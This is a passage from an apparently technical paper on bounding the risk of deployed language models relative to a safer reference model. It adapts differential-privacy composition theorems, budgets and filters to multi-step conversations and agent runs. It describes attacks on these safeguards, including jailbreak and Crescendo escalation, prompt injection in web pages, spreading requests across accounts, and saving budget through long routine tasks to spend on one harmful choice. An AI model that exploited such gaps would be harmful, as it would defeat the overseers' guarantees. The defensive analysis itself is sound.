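Defenders of direct limits can reply that a reference model does not avoid the problem, because someone still has to measure the reference risk η, usually with a checker. A jailbreak can also raise η unless the reference model is never given the prompt, as in VALID. This is fair, but a ratio bound still covers forbidden outputs that the checker misses.

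A stronger reply is to limit actions wherever possible. A prompt may lead an agent to attempt a $10,000 transfer, but it cannot change the $100 limit in the payment software. The limit also holds against untested attacks, although the agent may still pay a fraudster $90.

For everything else, the deployer can keep measuring after release. Bensalem and colleagues propose "robust" contracts, whose guarantees would weaken in proportion to how far conditions drift from the assumptions. These contracts require a measure of distance between plans, which does not yet exist for language models.

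Bhardwaj and colleagues offer a test that an operator can check after every mission. To certify a success rate above 80%, the operator keeps a score that starts at 1. With one choice of settings, each success multiplies the score by 1.125 and each failure halves it. The system is certified when the score reaches 20, which takes 26 missions if all of them succeed. If each mission's chance of success, given the earlier results, is at most 80%, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the operator checks it.

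However, the certificate is permanent. In one check of the software, it remained in force through 340 consecutive failures, as expected from the theory, because it shows only that the evidence was once strong enough. To detect a decline, the operator would need a second test that bets on failures. Even that test needs some failures first, so it suits violations that a deployer can tolerate a few times, such as wrongly approved refunds, but would come too late for a nerve agent recipe.

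## Whether guarantees add up over turns and agent steps

A deployer who can bound the risk of one reply still needs a bound for a conversation of fifty replies or an agent run of a hundred steps. Not every guarantee that holds for a single output holds for a series of them. Fioretto and colleagues give the example of k-anonymity, an older privacy standard under which each person in a published table shares details such as age range and postcode with at least k − 1 others. Suppose Marcia appears in two such tables with k = 4, one from her employer and one from a credit company. Only one combination of age range, postcode and credit score occurs in both, so anyone who knows that she is in both tables learns her credit score, even though each table meets the standard.

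Differential privacy avoids this failure because its composition theorems show how ε and δ grow when an analyst runs many mechanisms on the same people's data.

### The basic theorem

If k mechanisms are each (ε, δ)-differentially private, their combined outputs are (kε, kδ)-differentially private. For δ = 0, the proof multiplies the mechanisms' probability ratios, and the chain rule of probability extends it to transcripts.

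Let h_t be everything that comes before the model's output y_t at step t, including earlier outputs, the user's messages and the results of tools. The probability of a whole transcript is the product of the probabilities of its parts, each given what came before. Suppose the deployed model p and the reference r face the same user and the same tools. The factors for the user's messages and the tool results are then identical for both models and cancel, which leaves

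p(transcript) / r(transcript) = Π p(y_t|h_t) / r(y_t|h_t) ≤ e^(ε₁ + … + ε_T).

A failure allowance δ also adds up over steps. At each step, the part of p that exceeds e^ε · r has probability at most δ. If we remove that part at every step, what remains obeys the ratio bound through all T steps, and the removed parts total at most Tδ. Any event F in the transcript therefore satisfies p(F) ≤ e^(Tε) · r(F) + Tδ.

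An attacker reads each answer before writing the next message. Privacy researchers call this adaptive composition, and Dwork and colleagues model it as a game. In each round, an adversary picks two neighbouring datasets and a mechanism, sees one output, and uses it to plan the next round. The mechanisms always run on the datasets that contain Bob's record in one version of the game, and on the datasets where junk replaces it in the other. The composition theorem limits how well the adversary can tell the two versions apart, whatever strategy it uses.

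For containment, the two versions are a conversation with the deployed model and a conversation with the reference. The proof holds for any attacker strategy, because the attacker reacts only to the text and reacts the same way to the same text in both versions. However, the ratio bound must hold after every history, not just on average over typical conversations, because the attacker helps write the history.

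With ε = 0.1 at each step, no output is more than about 1.1 times as likely as under the reference. Over 100 steps the ε values add up to 10, so a whole transcript can be up to about 22,000 times as likely as under the reference.

### The advanced theorem

With δ = 0, no theorem can give a better general bound than kε for k steps. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) shows this with Laplace noise, where some outputs reach the full ratio of e^ε at every step. But those outputs are very rare, because the noise has to fall on the same side every time.

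Randomised response shows how rarely the total privacy loss reaches its worst case. With ε = 0.1, a respondent tells the truth with probability 52.5%. The log-ratio of a response's probability under the respondent's true answer to its probability under the other answer is +0.1 when the respondent tells the truth and −0.1 otherwise. Over 100 questions, the total reaches 10 only if all 100 responses are true, which has a probability of about 10^-28. The average total is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1.

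Dwork and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem. If each of k mechanisms is ε-differentially private, then for any δ′ > 0 the whole sequence is (ε′, δ′)-differentially private with

ε′ = ε·√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

The proof follows the log-ratio Z_t at each step, for outputs drawn from p:

1. Both p/r and r/p are at most e^ε, so Z_t lies between −ε and ε.
2. The average of Z_t is the KL divergence of p from r. Adding the KL divergence of r from p, which is never negative, gives Σ (p − r)·ln(p/r). The logarithm is at most ε in size, and |p − r| is at most (e^ε − 1) times the smaller of the two probabilities. The smaller probabilities sum to at most 1, so the average is at most ε(e^ε − 1), or roughly ε².
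3. This holds after every history, so the total drifts upwards by at most kε(e^ε − 1) over k steps. Azuma's inequality limits how far a sum of bounded random steps can stray above its drift. The excess is greater than ε·√(2k ln(1/δ′)) with probability at most δ′.

For ε = 0.1, k = 100 and δ′ = 10^-6, the two terms are 5.26 and 1.05. The total is about 6.3, so the maximum factor falls from 22,000 to about 550.

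| Steps at ε = 0.1 | Basic total | Advanced total (δ′ = 10^-6) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 27.1 |

The advanced theorem gives a looser bound than the basic one for runs of up to 34 steps, because its square-root term is large at first. In very long runs the drift term dominates, and the total again grows in proportion to the number of steps. A total of 27 nats allows probabilities to differ by a factor of several hundred billion. The advanced theorem also helps only when ε is small at each step. With ε = 1, its drift term alone adds 1.7 per step, more than the basic theorem's total of 1 per step.

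### The exact worst case

Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, found the best possible bound on the total privacy loss from k mechanisms. When an observer guesses from the output which of two datasets produced it, the (ε, δ) inequality limits how rare the two possible mistakes can be. A version of randomised response reaches that limit exactly. By an older theorem in statistics, anyone can therefore simulate the output of any other (ε, δ) mechanism by randomly altering the answer from randomised response. An adaptive sequence of k such mechanisms thus reveals no more than k independent randomised responses.

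What remains is counting. For δ = 0 and each whole number i up to k/2, the sequence is ((k − 2i)ε, δ_i)-differentially private, where

δ_i = Σ C(k, ℓ)·(e^((k−ℓ)ε) − e^((k−2i+ℓ)ε)) / (1 + e^ε)^k, summed over ℓ from 0 to i − 1.

Here C(k, ℓ) is the number of ways to choose which ℓ of the k answers are false. For 100 steps at ε = 0.1, setting i = 26 gives a total of 4.8 with δ of about 8 × 10^-7. The advanced theorem's total of 6.3 is 31% higher, consistent with the comparison in *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015), where that theorem gave totals 30–40% above the optimum. Kairouz and colleagues also offer a simpler formula, which gives 5.8 for the same 100 steps.

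### Rényi accounting

The exact calculation becomes intractable when the steps have many different values of ε. Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, avoids this problem with a family of divergences that simply add up. For an order α > 1, the Rényi divergence is

D_α(p‖r) = (1/(α − 1)) · ln Σ r(y)·(p(y)/r(y))^α.

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches the KL divergence as α falls to 1 and the max divergence as α approaches infinity. Orders in between give extra weight to large probability ratios without depending only on the largest one.

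Suppose the first step has a divergence of at most a, and the second has a divergence of at most b after every possible first output. The sum in the formula for both steps splits into a sum over first outputs, with each term multiplied by a sum over second outputs. Every inner sum is at most e^((α−1)b), so this bound can be factored out. The remaining outer sum is at most e^((α−1)a), so the total divergence is at most a + b. A privacy accountant can add up the divergences for many orders α at once and pick the order that gives the tightest bound at the end.

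The Rényi divergence also gives an event bound without any failure allowance:

p(F) ≤ (e^(D_α(p‖r)) · r(F))^((α−1)/α).

If the ratio at each step lies between e^-ε and e^ε, the Rényi divergence of order α is at most αε²/2 per step. Over 100 steps at ε = 0.1, the total is at most α/2. Suppose the reference model produces a forbidden transcript once in ten million runs. The tightest bound then comes from α of about 5.7, and the deployed model produces a forbidden transcript with probability at most 1.8 × 10^-5. The advanced composition theorem gives a weaker bound of 5.6 × 10^-5, partly because it uses a looser estimate of the drift over the 100 steps, 1.05 instead of 0.5. With a drift of 0.5, it would give about 3.3 × 10^-5.

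Mironov compared several bounds on up to 250 repetitions of randomised response and of Laplace noise. Bounds that used the mechanism's own Rényi divergences were tighter than those from the general theorems he plotted, which use only ε. A deployer who can calculate a sampling method's Rényi divergences should therefore do so.

### One-sided bounds

The improvements on the basic total in the last three sections all require both a lower and an upper limit on the ratio. Differential privacy provides both because neighbouring datasets are interchangeable, but containment usually provides only the upper limit. None of the composition papers above covers a one-sided bound over many steps, but a short construction shows that the basic total cannot be improved in that case.

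Suppose a set S of outputs has total probability e^-ε under the reference, and the deployed model samples from the reference but keeps only outputs in S. Every output the deployed model can produce is then exactly e^ε times as likely as under the reference. The log-ratio at each step is always ε, so the log-ratios of different steps cannot partly cancel, and after T steps they always add up to exactly εT.

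With ε = 0.1, S has a probability of 90.5% under the reference. For example, an agent might discard the lowest-scoring 9.5% of the reference's options at every step. After 100 steps, its transcript always falls in a set that the reference would reach with probability e^-10, or about once in 22,000 runs. If that set is forbidden, the basic event bound holds with equality. A failure allowance of 10^-6 lowers the total ε only from 10 to 9.999999.

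Steinke explains why the average log-ratio cannot equal ε in the privacy setting. If it did, p would be e^ε times r on every output, and the probabilities under p would sum to e^ε instead of 1. This argument holds only if p and r have the same possible outputs. In the construction, r also produces outputs outside S, where p is zero, so the ratio of r to p is infinite there.

The general case looks much the same. Whenever p ≤ e^ε · r, the reference can be written as a mixture:

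r = e^-ε · p + (1 − e^-ε) · r′,

where r′ is some other distribution. The reference therefore behaves exactly like the deployed model with probability e^-ε at each step, and like it for a whole run with probability at least e^(-εT). If the deployed model's runs are always harmful, the reference's runs are harmful at least that often. This is the basic theorem again, read from the reference's side.

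A weak lower limit on the ratio still reduces the total that can build up, though by less than a symmetric limit does. Suppose the ratio at each step can rise to e^0.1 and fall as low as e^-1. The average log-ratio can then be as high as 0.042 per step, compared with 0.005 when the lower limit is e^-0.1. Over 100 steps, the average total can reach 4.2 instead of 0.5, and an unlucky run can exceed that average.

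The deployer could enforce a symmetric limit by sometimes answering from the reference's distribution. For ε = 0.1, though, the system would have to do this at least 90.5% of the time, so users would get little benefit from the stronger model.

Some methods, such as best-of-n, do better than the worst case even without a lower limit on their log-ratios, because those log-ratios vary. If a fraction u of the reference's replies score below a given reply, best-of-n multiplies that reply's probability by about n·u^(n−1), which reaches n only for the very best replies. For n = 10, this gives a Rényi divergence of order 2 of at most 1.66 nats per step, compared with a max divergence of 2.30. Over ten steps, the totals are 16.6 and 23 nats. If the reference produces a forbidden transcript once in 100 million runs, the Rényi event bound is about 40%, while the basic bound is above 1 and therefore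 uninformative. 40% is still far too high for a dangerous agent, but accounting for the actual method can help when the general theorem cannot.

### Selecting steps and selecting plans

A quantilizer samples from the highest-scoring fraction q of the reference's actions, so every action it can take is exactly 1/q times as likely as under the reference. Quantilizing each step is therefore the worst-case construction with ε = ln(1/q), and the per-step bounds add up in full.

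If q = 0.1 and an agent quantilizes each step of a ten-step task separately, every choice comes from the top tenth, and the transcript can be 10^10 times as likely as under the reference. The reference would produce a run with all ten choices in the top tenth once in ten billion runs, while this agent produces only such runs. If the agent instead draws complete ten-step plans from the reference, ranks them and samples from the top tenth, the factor is 10 for the whole task.

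Suppose one in a million of the reference's plans causes a disaster. With whole-plan selection, the probability of a disaster is at most one in 100,000. With step-by-step selection, the bound is 10^10 × 10^-6 = 10,000, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1. Both agents use the same reference and the same q, so the difference comes entirely from whether they select whole plans or individual steps.

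Selecting whole plans is often impractical. An agent that sends emails cannot try ten complete runs and keep the best, because the recipients would get the emails from all ten. It needs a good simulator, or it has to commit to a plan before it knows how anyone will respond. The agent can instead select very weakly at each step. To keep the total factor at 10, it must sample from the top 79% of actions at each of ten steps, or the top 97.7% at each of 100, so it does little more than imitate the reference.

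The same multiplication affects consensus sampling, where several models have to agree on a reply. With four rounds, the factor is 4 for one reply and about a million for ten.

### Adding up the risk of each step

The totals above apply to any forbidden set, including sets of transcripts that look harmful only as a whole. But many forbidden events happen in a single step, such as an unauthorised payment or a reply that contains a nerve agent recipe. For these events, if the reference is reliable at every step, the deployer can get a much better bound by adding the risks from each step instead of multiplying the ratios.

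This requires two assumptions:

- A transcript is forbidden only if at least one of its steps is forbidden.
- After every possible history h, the reference produces a forbidden output at the next step with probability at most η.

The proof needs only the event bound for one step. After any history, the deployed model produces a forbidden output at the next step with probability at most e^ε · η. Each forbidden transcript has a first forbidden step, and the probability that this is step t is at most e^ε · η. Adding up the T possibilities gives

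p(F) ≤ T · e^ε · η.

If each step has a failure allowance δ, the bound is T·(e^ε · η + δ). The factor e^ε appears once instead of T times. The bound holds even if the deployed model steers the conversation towards histories that the reference would rarely reach, because the reference is assumed to be safe there too.

With η = 10^-9, ε = 0.1 and 100 steps, the reference's risk over the whole transcript is at most 10^-7. The methods bound the deployed model's risk as follows.

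| Method | Bound on p(F) | Needs a lower limit on the ratio? | Needs a safe reference after every history? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding step risks | 1.1 × 10^-7 | No | Yes |
| Optimal theorem | 1.3 × 10^-5 | Yes | No |
| Rényi accounting | 1.8 × 10^-5 | Yes | No |
| Advanced theorem | 5.6 × 10^-5 | Yes | No |
| Basic theorem | 2.2 × 10^-3 | No | No |

Adding the step risks gives a bound 20,000 times lower than the basic theorem's and only 10% above the reference's own risk. The gap between the two bounds widens with ε. At ε = 3 over 100 steps, the basic theorem multiplies the reference's risk by e^300, whereas the step risks add up to 2 × 10^-6. For an agent that quantilizes each of ten steps at q = 0.1, the transcript bound was vacuous, but adding the step risks gives a bound of 10 × 10 × 10^-9 = 10^-7.

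For a one-sided guarantee, the choice is between the basic theorem and the sum of step risks. The composition theorems that made differential privacy practical for long sequences of queries help little here, and the guarantee depends mostly on the assumption about histories.

### Unusual histories

Testers usually measure a reference model on conversations that the reference would have, but the deployed model can have different ones. Suppose a conversation has five replies in which the model could move closer to a dangerous subject, and the reference does so each time with probability 1/20. If it has done so all five times, it gives a dangerous recipe in the sixth reply with probability 1/10. The reference then gives the recipe in about 3 out of 100 million conversations, so a tester could easily sample a million without seeing it once.

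If e^ε = 20, the deployed model may move closer to the recipe each time and then give it with certainty, without breaking the ratio bound. A deployer who took 3 × 10^-8 as the reference risk at every step would calculate a risk below 4 × 10^-6 for the six replies. That calculation is wrong because the reference risk, η, is 1/10 after that history.

The deployer might hope that such histories are too rare to matter. Let β be the probability that a run of the reference ever reaches a history after which its risk exceeds η. The two ways of composing can then be combined. The basic theorem limits how often the deployed model reaches a bad history, and the sum of step risks covers everything else:

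p(F) ≤ e^(Tε) · β + T · e^ε · η.

With ε = 0.1 and 100 steps, the first term is 22,000 · β. It is no larger than the second term only if the reference reaches a bad history less than once in 200 billion runs, which no deployer could confirm by sampling. The requirement gets far stricter as ε grows, and at ε = 3 no realistic β would be small enough.

An attacker makes this worse by writing part of the history. The bound on the reference's risk must hold after every history, including jailbreaks and slow escalations such as Crescendo. Someone would have to show that no sequence of messages raises that risk above η, which is close to the problem the reference was supposed to solve.

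### Text that others write

Agents also read web pages, emails and files, in which someone can hide instructions (prompt injection). The ratio bound still holds, because the deployed model and the reference read the same page and the factor for the page cancels. But the reference may also follow the hidden instructions. If it does so half the time, η after that history is 1/2, and neither way of composing the guarantees rules anything out.

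A test that replays recorded tool results can miss this, because the records contain only past web page content and the assumption has to cover whatever an attacker puts on those pages later.

One solution is to use a reference that sees neither the prompt nor the history, such as the small guide model in VALID, so that its distribution r(y) is the same at every step. If the set of forbidden replies is also the same at every step, the assumption about histories becomes an assumption about a single number, r(F), which no attacker can change. In the earlier example with a fixed threshold of 10 bits, the risk was at most about one in a million per reply. Over 100 replies, it is therefore at most about one in 10,000, whatever text comes from the user or a web page.

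A fixed threshold still rejects many long answers. The bound also requires that nobody can make a harmless reply forbidden by changing the context. For example, "yes" is a common reply under any reference, but it may be the help a user needs if they have just asked whether a described synthesis will produce a nerve agent. A reference that ignores the history gives "yes" the same high probability whatever the user asked, so r(F) is no longer small once F includes it.

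### Harm that no single step contains

A sequence of steps can break a rule even if each step is harmless by itself. Suppose an agent may make payments of up to $100 but must not send any one recipient more than $1,000 in total. Twelve payments of $90 to the same recipient add up to $1,080, which breaks the rule even though each payment is under the $100 limit.

We can always assign the harm to one step by calling the step that completes it forbidden. Here that is the twelfth payment, which takes the total from $990 to $1,080. The first assumption then holds, but the second fails. After eleven payments of $90, the reference may well make a twelfth, because it looks like all the other payments. If the reference does so one time in five, η after that history is 0.2 instead of 10^-9.

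Transcript-level composition can handle this case because its forbidden set can contain any transcripts. If the reference makes each such payment independently with probability 1/5, it makes twelve in a row about four times in a billion runs. But a deployed model with e^ε = 5 can make all twelve with certainty, since the permitted factor over twelve steps is 5^12, or about 244 million.

A program can easily keep a running total of payments to each recipient and block any payment that would exceed the limit, regardless of either model's output. This works because software can add up amounts of money. For answers to chemistry questions, someone first has to define what the total measures and how much each answer adds to it.

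## Whether a safety budget can be spent like a privacy budget

The standard composition theorems assume that the number of steps and the ε of each step are fixed before the process starts. A deployer usually knows neither, because a conversation goes on until the user stops, and a hard question may need a much larger departure from the reference model than a greeting does. A budget is more practical because the deployer fixes only the total ε in advance and decides along the way how to spend it.

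### Filters and odometers

Privacy researchers had the same problem with analysts who choose each question in the light of earlier answers. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, give the example of an analyst who keeps putting noisy questions to a dataset until an answer exceeds some threshold. The run might last five questions or five thousand, so no ε chosen beforehand describes it. They define two tools for such cases:

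- A privacy filter starts from a total (ε, δ). Before each step, it checks the costs so far plus the cost of the proposed step, and halts the process if they would exceed the total. The whole interaction is then (ε, δ)-differentially private.
- A privacy odometer has no preset total. After each step it gives an upper limit on the privacy loss so far, and with probability at least 1 − δ all of its readings are correct.

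Under the basic composition theorem, privacy losses add up, so a filter and an odometer need only addition. The advanced theorem gives smaller totals, but they are harder to use this way. Someone who follows the running loss could stop when it happens to be unusually high, and a random total watched for long enough will eventually exceed any fixed number of standard deviations. Rogers and colleagues prove that a filter can still come within a constant factor of the advanced theorem, but that an odometer's bound sometimes has to be slightly looser.

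Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, removed the constant factor for filters. The analyst chooses each ε_t after seeing the earlier outputs, and may continue as long as

√(2 ln(1/δ) · Σε_t²) + ½ · Σε_t² ≤ ε,

where the sums include the step about to run. With δ = 10^-6 and a total ε of 5.8, the squares can add up to 1. That allows 100 steps at 0.1, 25 steps at 0.2, 400 steps at 0.05, or any mixture that the analyst settles on along the way.

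One-sided ratio bounds do not allow this square-root saving, so a containment filter has to simply add the bounds. This works however the deployer chooses the steps, as long as the bounds along every possible transcript add up to at most the total K.

A filter could also subtract from the budget the privacy loss of the actual output instead of that of the worst possible output. Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon (2026), in *Realisation-Level Privacy Filtering*, show that this can fail badly when δ is above zero. Suppose a mechanism reveals a secret with probability δ and otherwise returns a blank. A blank uses none of the budget, so a naive filter keeps permitting new tries, and the secret is eventually certain to come out. Their filter avoids this by setting a maximum number of rounds and by deciding whether to accept another request before the current output is known.

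With δ = 0, it is safe to deduct from the budget based on actual outputs. For containment, this is because the software limits the next ratio to e^(K − s) when the transcript so far is e^s times as likely under the deployed model as under the reference, so the total ratio never exceeds e^K. A token that is equally likely under both models then uses none of the budget, even if the deployed model could have chosen one that used much more.

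### A budget for every token

*Anchored Decoding* applies a budget to a single reply. It combines a capable model L, which may have memorised copyrighted books, with a reference model r trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. The user sets a total budget K for a reply of up to T tokens, so the average budget per token is k = K/T.

At each token, the software looks for the distribution p that is closest to L, measured by KL divergence, among those whose KL divergence from r is at most the current limit k_t. The solution is a weighted geometric mean,

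p(y) = r(y)^w · L(y)^(1−w) / Z,

where Z rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If L is already within the limit, w is 0 and the token comes from L. If the limit is zero, w is 1 and the token comes from the reference. Otherwise a short numerical search finds the w at which the divergence equals k_t.

Suppose L gives the next word of a memorised novel a probability of 98% and the reference gives it 1%. With equal weights, the geometric mean gives it 41%, at a KL divergence of 1.23 nats from the reference. The word is now 41 times as likely as under the reference, a log-ratio of 3.7 nats, so the KL limit does little to bound the probability of this particular word.

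The paper also derives a version for max divergence, whose solution is

p(y) = min( c · L(y), e^(k_t) · r(y) ),

with c chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. This follows L, scaled up by c, but cuts off any token that would exceed the ratio bound. With the same limit of 1.23 nats, the memorised word gets a probability of 3.4% instead of 41%.

### Saving and debt

The limit k_t changes from token to token. Before token t, it is

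k_t = max(0, t·k − spent so far − d),

where d is a debt charged for the prompt. Unspent allowance carries over. If k is 1 nat, there is no debt and the first three tokens cost 0.1 each, the fourth may cost up to 3.7.

The debt accounts for prompts, such as the first line of a famous novel, that are likely to make the model reproduce memorised text. To calculate it, the software averages the five largest positive values of ln(L/r) across the prompt's tokens. With a debt of 6 nats and k = 1, the first six tokens of the reply come entirely from the reference.

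The proof that these limits keep the whole reply within K runs as follows, for both divergences:

1. Let S_t be the total spent after t tokens. Token t can spend at most max(0, t·k − d − S_(t−1)), so S_t is at most the larger of S_(t−1) and t·k − d.
2. By induction from the first token, S_t ≤ max(0, t·k − d). After T tokens, the total is therefore at most K, and less if there was a debt.
3. For max divergence, the log-ratio of any reply is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. Each of these is at most what the software charged for that token, so the sum is at most K.
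4. For KL divergence, the chain rule says that the divergence of the whole reply is the average, over replies, of the sum of the token divergences. Every such sum is at most K, so the average is too.

A max-divergence budget gives a much stronger guarantee than a KL budget of the same size. Suppose the reference model produces a certain set of replies once in a billion times. Under a max-divergence budget of 2 nats, the deployed model can produce them at most 7.4 times in a billion. Under a KL budget of 2 nats, it can produce them about 11% of the time. The paper uses KL in most of its experiments and describes a worst-case limit as too restrictive for copyright, since courts look at overall similarity rather than one highly probable token. Containment needs the max-divergence guarantee because even one forbidden reply may be too many.

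At each step, the max-divergence version also subtracts from the budget the highest log-ratio that any possible next token could have. Subtracting the log-ratio of the token actually drawn would satisfy the same bound and leave more of the budget for later tokens.

CP-Fuse, an earlier method by Abad and colleagues, also combines two models at every token, but without a budget. It assumes two equally capable models trained on separate shards of the data, as in CP-Δ. At each token, it picks the distribution that minimizes the larger of the KL divergences from the two models. The user has no setting to adjust, and the total divergence over a reply depends on how much the two models disagree. Anchored Decoding can use any capable model unchanged, but it needs a reference model that was not trained on the protected works.

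### The copying tests

The researchers paired two reference models, TinyComma (1.8 billion parameters, which they trained themselves) and Comma 7B, with three capable ones: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 4 Scout. Replies ran to 200 tokens, or 800 bytes for pairs whose models split text into tokens differently. The allowance k ranged from 0.1 to 20 nats per token, or 20 to 4,000 nats for a 200-token reply. The method's performance in these tests does not show what totals of this size can guarantee.

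They measured copying by prompting the models with passages from 16 copyrighted novels and scoring the overlap in six ways. A copying reduction of 75% means a method closed three quarters of the gap between the capable model and the reference. They measured factuality as the share of supported claims in generated biographies, and a judge model scored fluency from 1 to 5. The table gives each method's best results among settings that reduced copying by at least 75%. TokenSwap, another comparison method, takes the probabilities of common words from the small model.

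| Method | TinyComma and Llama 3.1 70B | Comma 7B and Llama 3.1 70B | Comma 7B and Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference alone | 9%, 3.0 | 16%, 4.1 | 16%, 4.1 |
| CP-Fuse | 20%, 3.21 | 23%, 3.75 | 37%, 4.30 |
| TokenSwap | 44%, 3.77 | 49%, 3.90 | Did not reach 75% |
| *Anchored Decoding* | 53%, 4.02 | 52%, 4.23 | 56%, 4.46 |

CP-Fuse was at a disadvantage because it was designed for two equal models, not a capable model and a weaker reference. The budgeted method still kept far more of the capable model's knowledge than the reference has. It ran 1.1 times slower than Llama 3.1 70B alone, compared with 1.3 times for CP-Fuse, because the reference was much smaller than the capable model.

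The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time. A fixed limit for each token, with no saving of unused budget for later tokens, gave a worse tradeoff between copying and quality. So did letting the capable model write freely until it had spent the whole budget and then switching to the reference, because copying tends to start early in a reply, when the capable model is still unrestrained. Removing the prompt debt also made the results worse. The max-divergence version had a better tradeoff for fluency than the KL version but a worse one for factuality.

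The loss of factuality suggests a problem for containment. The two models' predictions differ sharply where the capable model has memorised a novel, but also where it has learned a rare fact that the reference model has not. Both differences count equally against the budget, so a chemistry assistant would spend it on correct answers as well as dangerous ones.

### When the budget runs out

A privacy filter stops answering questions about the data once the privacy budget is used up, but the service can continue, because answers that don't draw on the private data use none of the budget. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) applies this to an assistant that writes candidate prompts from private records. The developer fixes the total number of private calls in advance, and every call counts, including retries and empty results. When the calls run out, a public default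 prompt fills the remaining places.

When a containment budget runs out, the reference model can take over. Its log-ratio to itself is zero, so it can keep writing indefinitely without adding to the total. A ratio budget is therefore less disruptive than the tail-risk budget of Pan and colleagues, under which the agent stops after a few failed retries.

Replies from the reference add nothing to the ratio bound, but each still carries its own risk η. Over a million replies at η = 10^-9, the total risk is about one in a thousand. The reference may also take over partway through a harmful text. Suppose the capable model has used the whole budget on the first half of a poison recipe. The reference must then continue a text it would almost never have started, and it may well finish the recipe. The transcript bound accounts for this, but the sum of step risks does not, unless the reference is safe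 even after such a beginning.

Switching an agent to a weaker model partway through a task may itself do damage. A weaker model that takes over while the agent is moving a company's customer records could leave them in a worse state than if the move had never started. The deployer would do better to check that enough budget remains before the agent starts a task it has to finish.

### Reply, session, account or deployment

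A total means little until someone decides what it covers.

| Budget charged to | What the total covers | How to get a fresh budget |
|---|---|---|
| A reply | One reply | Ask for the next part |
| A session | One conversation or agent run | Start a new session |
| An account | Everything one account receives | Open another account |
| The deployment | Everything the model writes | No way for a user |

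Anchored Decoding applies its budget to each reply separately. With K = 20 nats, a user who asks for 50 replies in a row gets 10,000 tokens and a combined total of up to 1,000 nats. The prompt debt depends slightly on earlier replies, since they are part of the prompt. But the debt is an average of five log-ratios, so it does not grow with the amount of budget already used.

Research on privacy for agents has been moving from single outputs to longer stretches of activity. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of agents that work with sensitive data, argue that privacy is a property of the whole execution, including the queries an agent writes, the rows it retrieves and the notes it stores. Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents*, measured the effect of giving each release its own budget. If an agent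 adds fresh noise to a patient's lab value every time a service asks for it, the service can combine the answers to estimate the true value more accurately. Its estimates were off by an average of 21.8% after one request and 6.2% after 16. Their system, RootGuard, adds noise to each private value once, stores the result, and computes everything else from it, so further requests reveal nothing new. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Profile-DP*, reach the same rule for user profiles, where reusing one noisy release causes no further privacy loss, while the losses from fresh releases add up.

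Part of this carries over to containment. If many users ask the same question, the deployer can store one reply and give it to all of them, and the chance that the reply is forbidden is the same as if one person had asked. Generating sixteen fresh replies instead creates sixteen chances of a forbidden one, so a budget has to count every press of a "regenerate" button. Storing replies does not help with new questions, which make up most of a long conversation.

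### Long agent runs

Suppose an agent takes 100 steps of 500 tokens each. At 0.1 nats per token, the total for the run is 5,000 nats. A limit of 20 nats for the whole run allows an average of 0.0004 per token, which makes the agent almost indistinguishable from the reference unless it concentrates the budget on the few tokens that matter.

If an agent can save unused budget, it can later spend it all on a single choice. After 40,000 routine tokens on which the two models agree, the agent has saved 16 nats, enough to make one choice nine million times as likely as under the reference model. An attacker could arrange this by giving the agent a long, routine task before the harmful request. The limit on the total still holds, but a deployer who worries about single actions should add a separate limit for each step.

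In private text generation, a fixed privacy budget can leave little benefit from the private data when it has to cover a long stretch of text. PMixED, a method that protects private training data, pulls the predictions of privately trained models towards those of a public one, much as a containment budget pulls a capable model towards its reference. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026) reports that PMixED kept at most 56% of the benefit of the private data, and only 1% to 3% when the same guarantee had to cover a million tokens. The paper's own method kept 98% throughout. It trains 128 versions of a model on overlapping halves of the data and adds noise only where their predictions differ. The predictions usually match, and the measured leakage was about 17% of the amount the method counted against its budget.

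A similar saving is unlikely for a containment budget. The 128 versions differ only in which records they were trained on, whereas a deployer wants the capable model because it gives answers that the reference would not. The guarantee also holds on average rather than in the worst case, and it limits only what an observer can infer about the training data. In one test, the models kept printing a planted phrase at almost the same rate, even though an observer could learn almost nothing from it about which data the model had used.

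A session-long budget worked better in *PlanTwin* (2026), which limits how much an agent may disclose about each data object to a planning model in the cloud. Over 58 tasks, the agent used up these limits and the software excluded eight objects, yet the average planning score fell only from 0.773 to 0.767. Running out did little harm because the planner could still use what it had already received, whereas an agent that runs out of ratio budget can no longer use the capable model.

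*PlanTwin* keeps a separate budget for each thing it protects. *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Renyi Filter* (2020) gives each person a budget and drops their data from the analysis once that budget is used up. A deployer could likewise keep a separate budget for each hazard, so that a long conversation about gardening would not use up the budget for nerve agents. But the software would then have to recognise which outputs belong to which hazard, and the guarantee would no longer cover harms that nobody had described.

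### Many accounts

Session and account budgets work only if the deployer can tell users apart. Someone with 1,000 accounts has 1,000 budgets, and can use what they learn from one account to write the prompts for the next. Differential privacy can account for this if the accounts share a total. *Concurrent Composition for Interactive Differential Privacy with Adaptive Privacy-Loss Parameters* (2023) constructs filters and odometers for several interactions that run at the same time, in which each query may depend on everything so far. The deployer still has to know which accounts should share a total.

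Setting a single budget for the whole deployment removes the need to tell users apart, but 20 nats spread evenly over a billion replies is only 0.00000002 nats each, so every user would in effect be talking to the reference model. One hostile user could also use up the entire budget in an afternoon and leave everyone else with that weaker model.

Whether a budget should cover each session or the whole deployment depends on the harm. A company that can tolerate one wrong refund in 10,000 can limit the rate with a budget for each session. If even one working recipe for a nerve agent is intolerable, the limit must apply to the total across all accounts over the deployment. A reference model that produces such a recipe with probability η = 10^-9 per reply would be expected to produce one in a billion replies, so no ratio budget is small enough for this harm without a safer reference model.

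### Resetting the budget

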